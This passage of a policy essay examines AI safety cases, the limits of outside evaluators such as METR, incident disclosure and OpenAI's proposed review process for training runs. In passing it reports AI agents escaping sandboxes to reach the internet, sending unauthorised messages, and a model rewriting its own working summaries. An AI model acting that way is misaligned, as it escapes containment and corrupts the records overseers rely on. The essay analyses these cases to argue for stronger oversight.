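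Because so few participants succeeded, the trial can't rule out a smaller effect. If each group had about 76 people, the percentages correspond to four successes with AI and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates then runs from about one-fifth to almost three, so the result is consistent with AI doubling a novice's chances. A trial of that size would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting a doubling. An 80% chance would have required around 320 people in each group.

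Applying the result to later models requires a further argument. METR made one for software in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in late 2025. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. Before extending this judgement to the new model, it considered whether the model's design, training or abilities to act had changed in ways relevant to risk, and it measured the time horizon again, which was 2 hours 42 minutes.

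Nobody has repeated the biology trial with 2026 models. On software tasks, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR revised its set of tasks between the two estimates, and gains in software may not carry over to biology, but the increase is large enough that a developer can't simply assume later models give novices no more help than earlier ones. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps people with laboratory training, who might gain more because they can already do the manual work.

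A developer can therefore cite the trial in a safety case for a model from mid-2025. For a later model, the trial is a starting point, and the developer has to add new laboratory results or rely on safeguards instead.

### Who checks the developers?

OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident. They published 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The first unauthorised message and the first warning both dated from May, so their task did not include finding out why nobody had acted on the warning. Louis Berger's review of the Florida bridge had the same weakness.

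METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says that they checked only for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

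The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and has produced several templates for AI safety cases. It is independent of the developers' management, but unlike ONR, it cannot withhold a licence. OpenAI makes the decision internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders.

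According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the laboratory, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This could solve the access problem that METR described, but it won't give the evaluators authority unless they can publish without permission or stop a run.

Those powers would probably have to come from a law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements, and for state laws until Congress acts. The October guidance from NIST and the security agencies is voluntary. It recommends independent external auditors and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, also covers confirming containment before agents resume work.

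At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model crosses one. InfoCom reports that the main measure would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code and outsiders can't verify them, so a limit based on perplexity would be of little use to an outside checker. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that the values are also hard to compare between laboratories.

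Outsiders also depend on developers to disclose incidents. A TechRadar contributor counts about 30 that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected someone outside the company. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. In September, it adopted a framework for publishing such cases regularly and described six new ones, one of which involved 27 instances of a model rewriting its own working summaries. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's caution that these cases don't show how often misalignment occurs. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the number of runs it examined, just as Waymo would have to publish the number of buses its cars met.

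### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a "north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines partly answer Feakins and colleagues, because they move the safety argument earlier, from release to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't cover deployment.

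A safety case would have to deal with the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of the run. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would review it:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
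- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissenting report is a deliberate search for defeaters. The rule to pause when a problem might invalidate the case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If that rule had been in force in May, agents reaching the internet from a sandbox should have been enough to stop the run.

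Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He also wants an attempt at a harmful action to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would matter a great deal for a safety case, because a blocked attempt shows that the model is disposed to try harmful actions, even though the safeguard worked. Written rules also depend on people who feel free to use them. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that the industry's problem lies deeper than specific rules, in its culture.

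METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the published developer policies it compares include conditions for halting development and deployment. Rules about when a developer may discount a bad result are much harder to find. OpenAI has a predefined rule that comes close. When its monitors raise a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule doesn't state what evidence is enough to call an alert false, or whether anyone else checks that judgement afterwards.

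A fuller rule could treat each claim separately. Any sandbox escape would count against the containment claim, however the engineers had configured the test. To discount the same escape as evidence about the model's disposition, the developer would have to reproduce the conditions and show someone outside the team that the model stops when it has reason to think the target is real.
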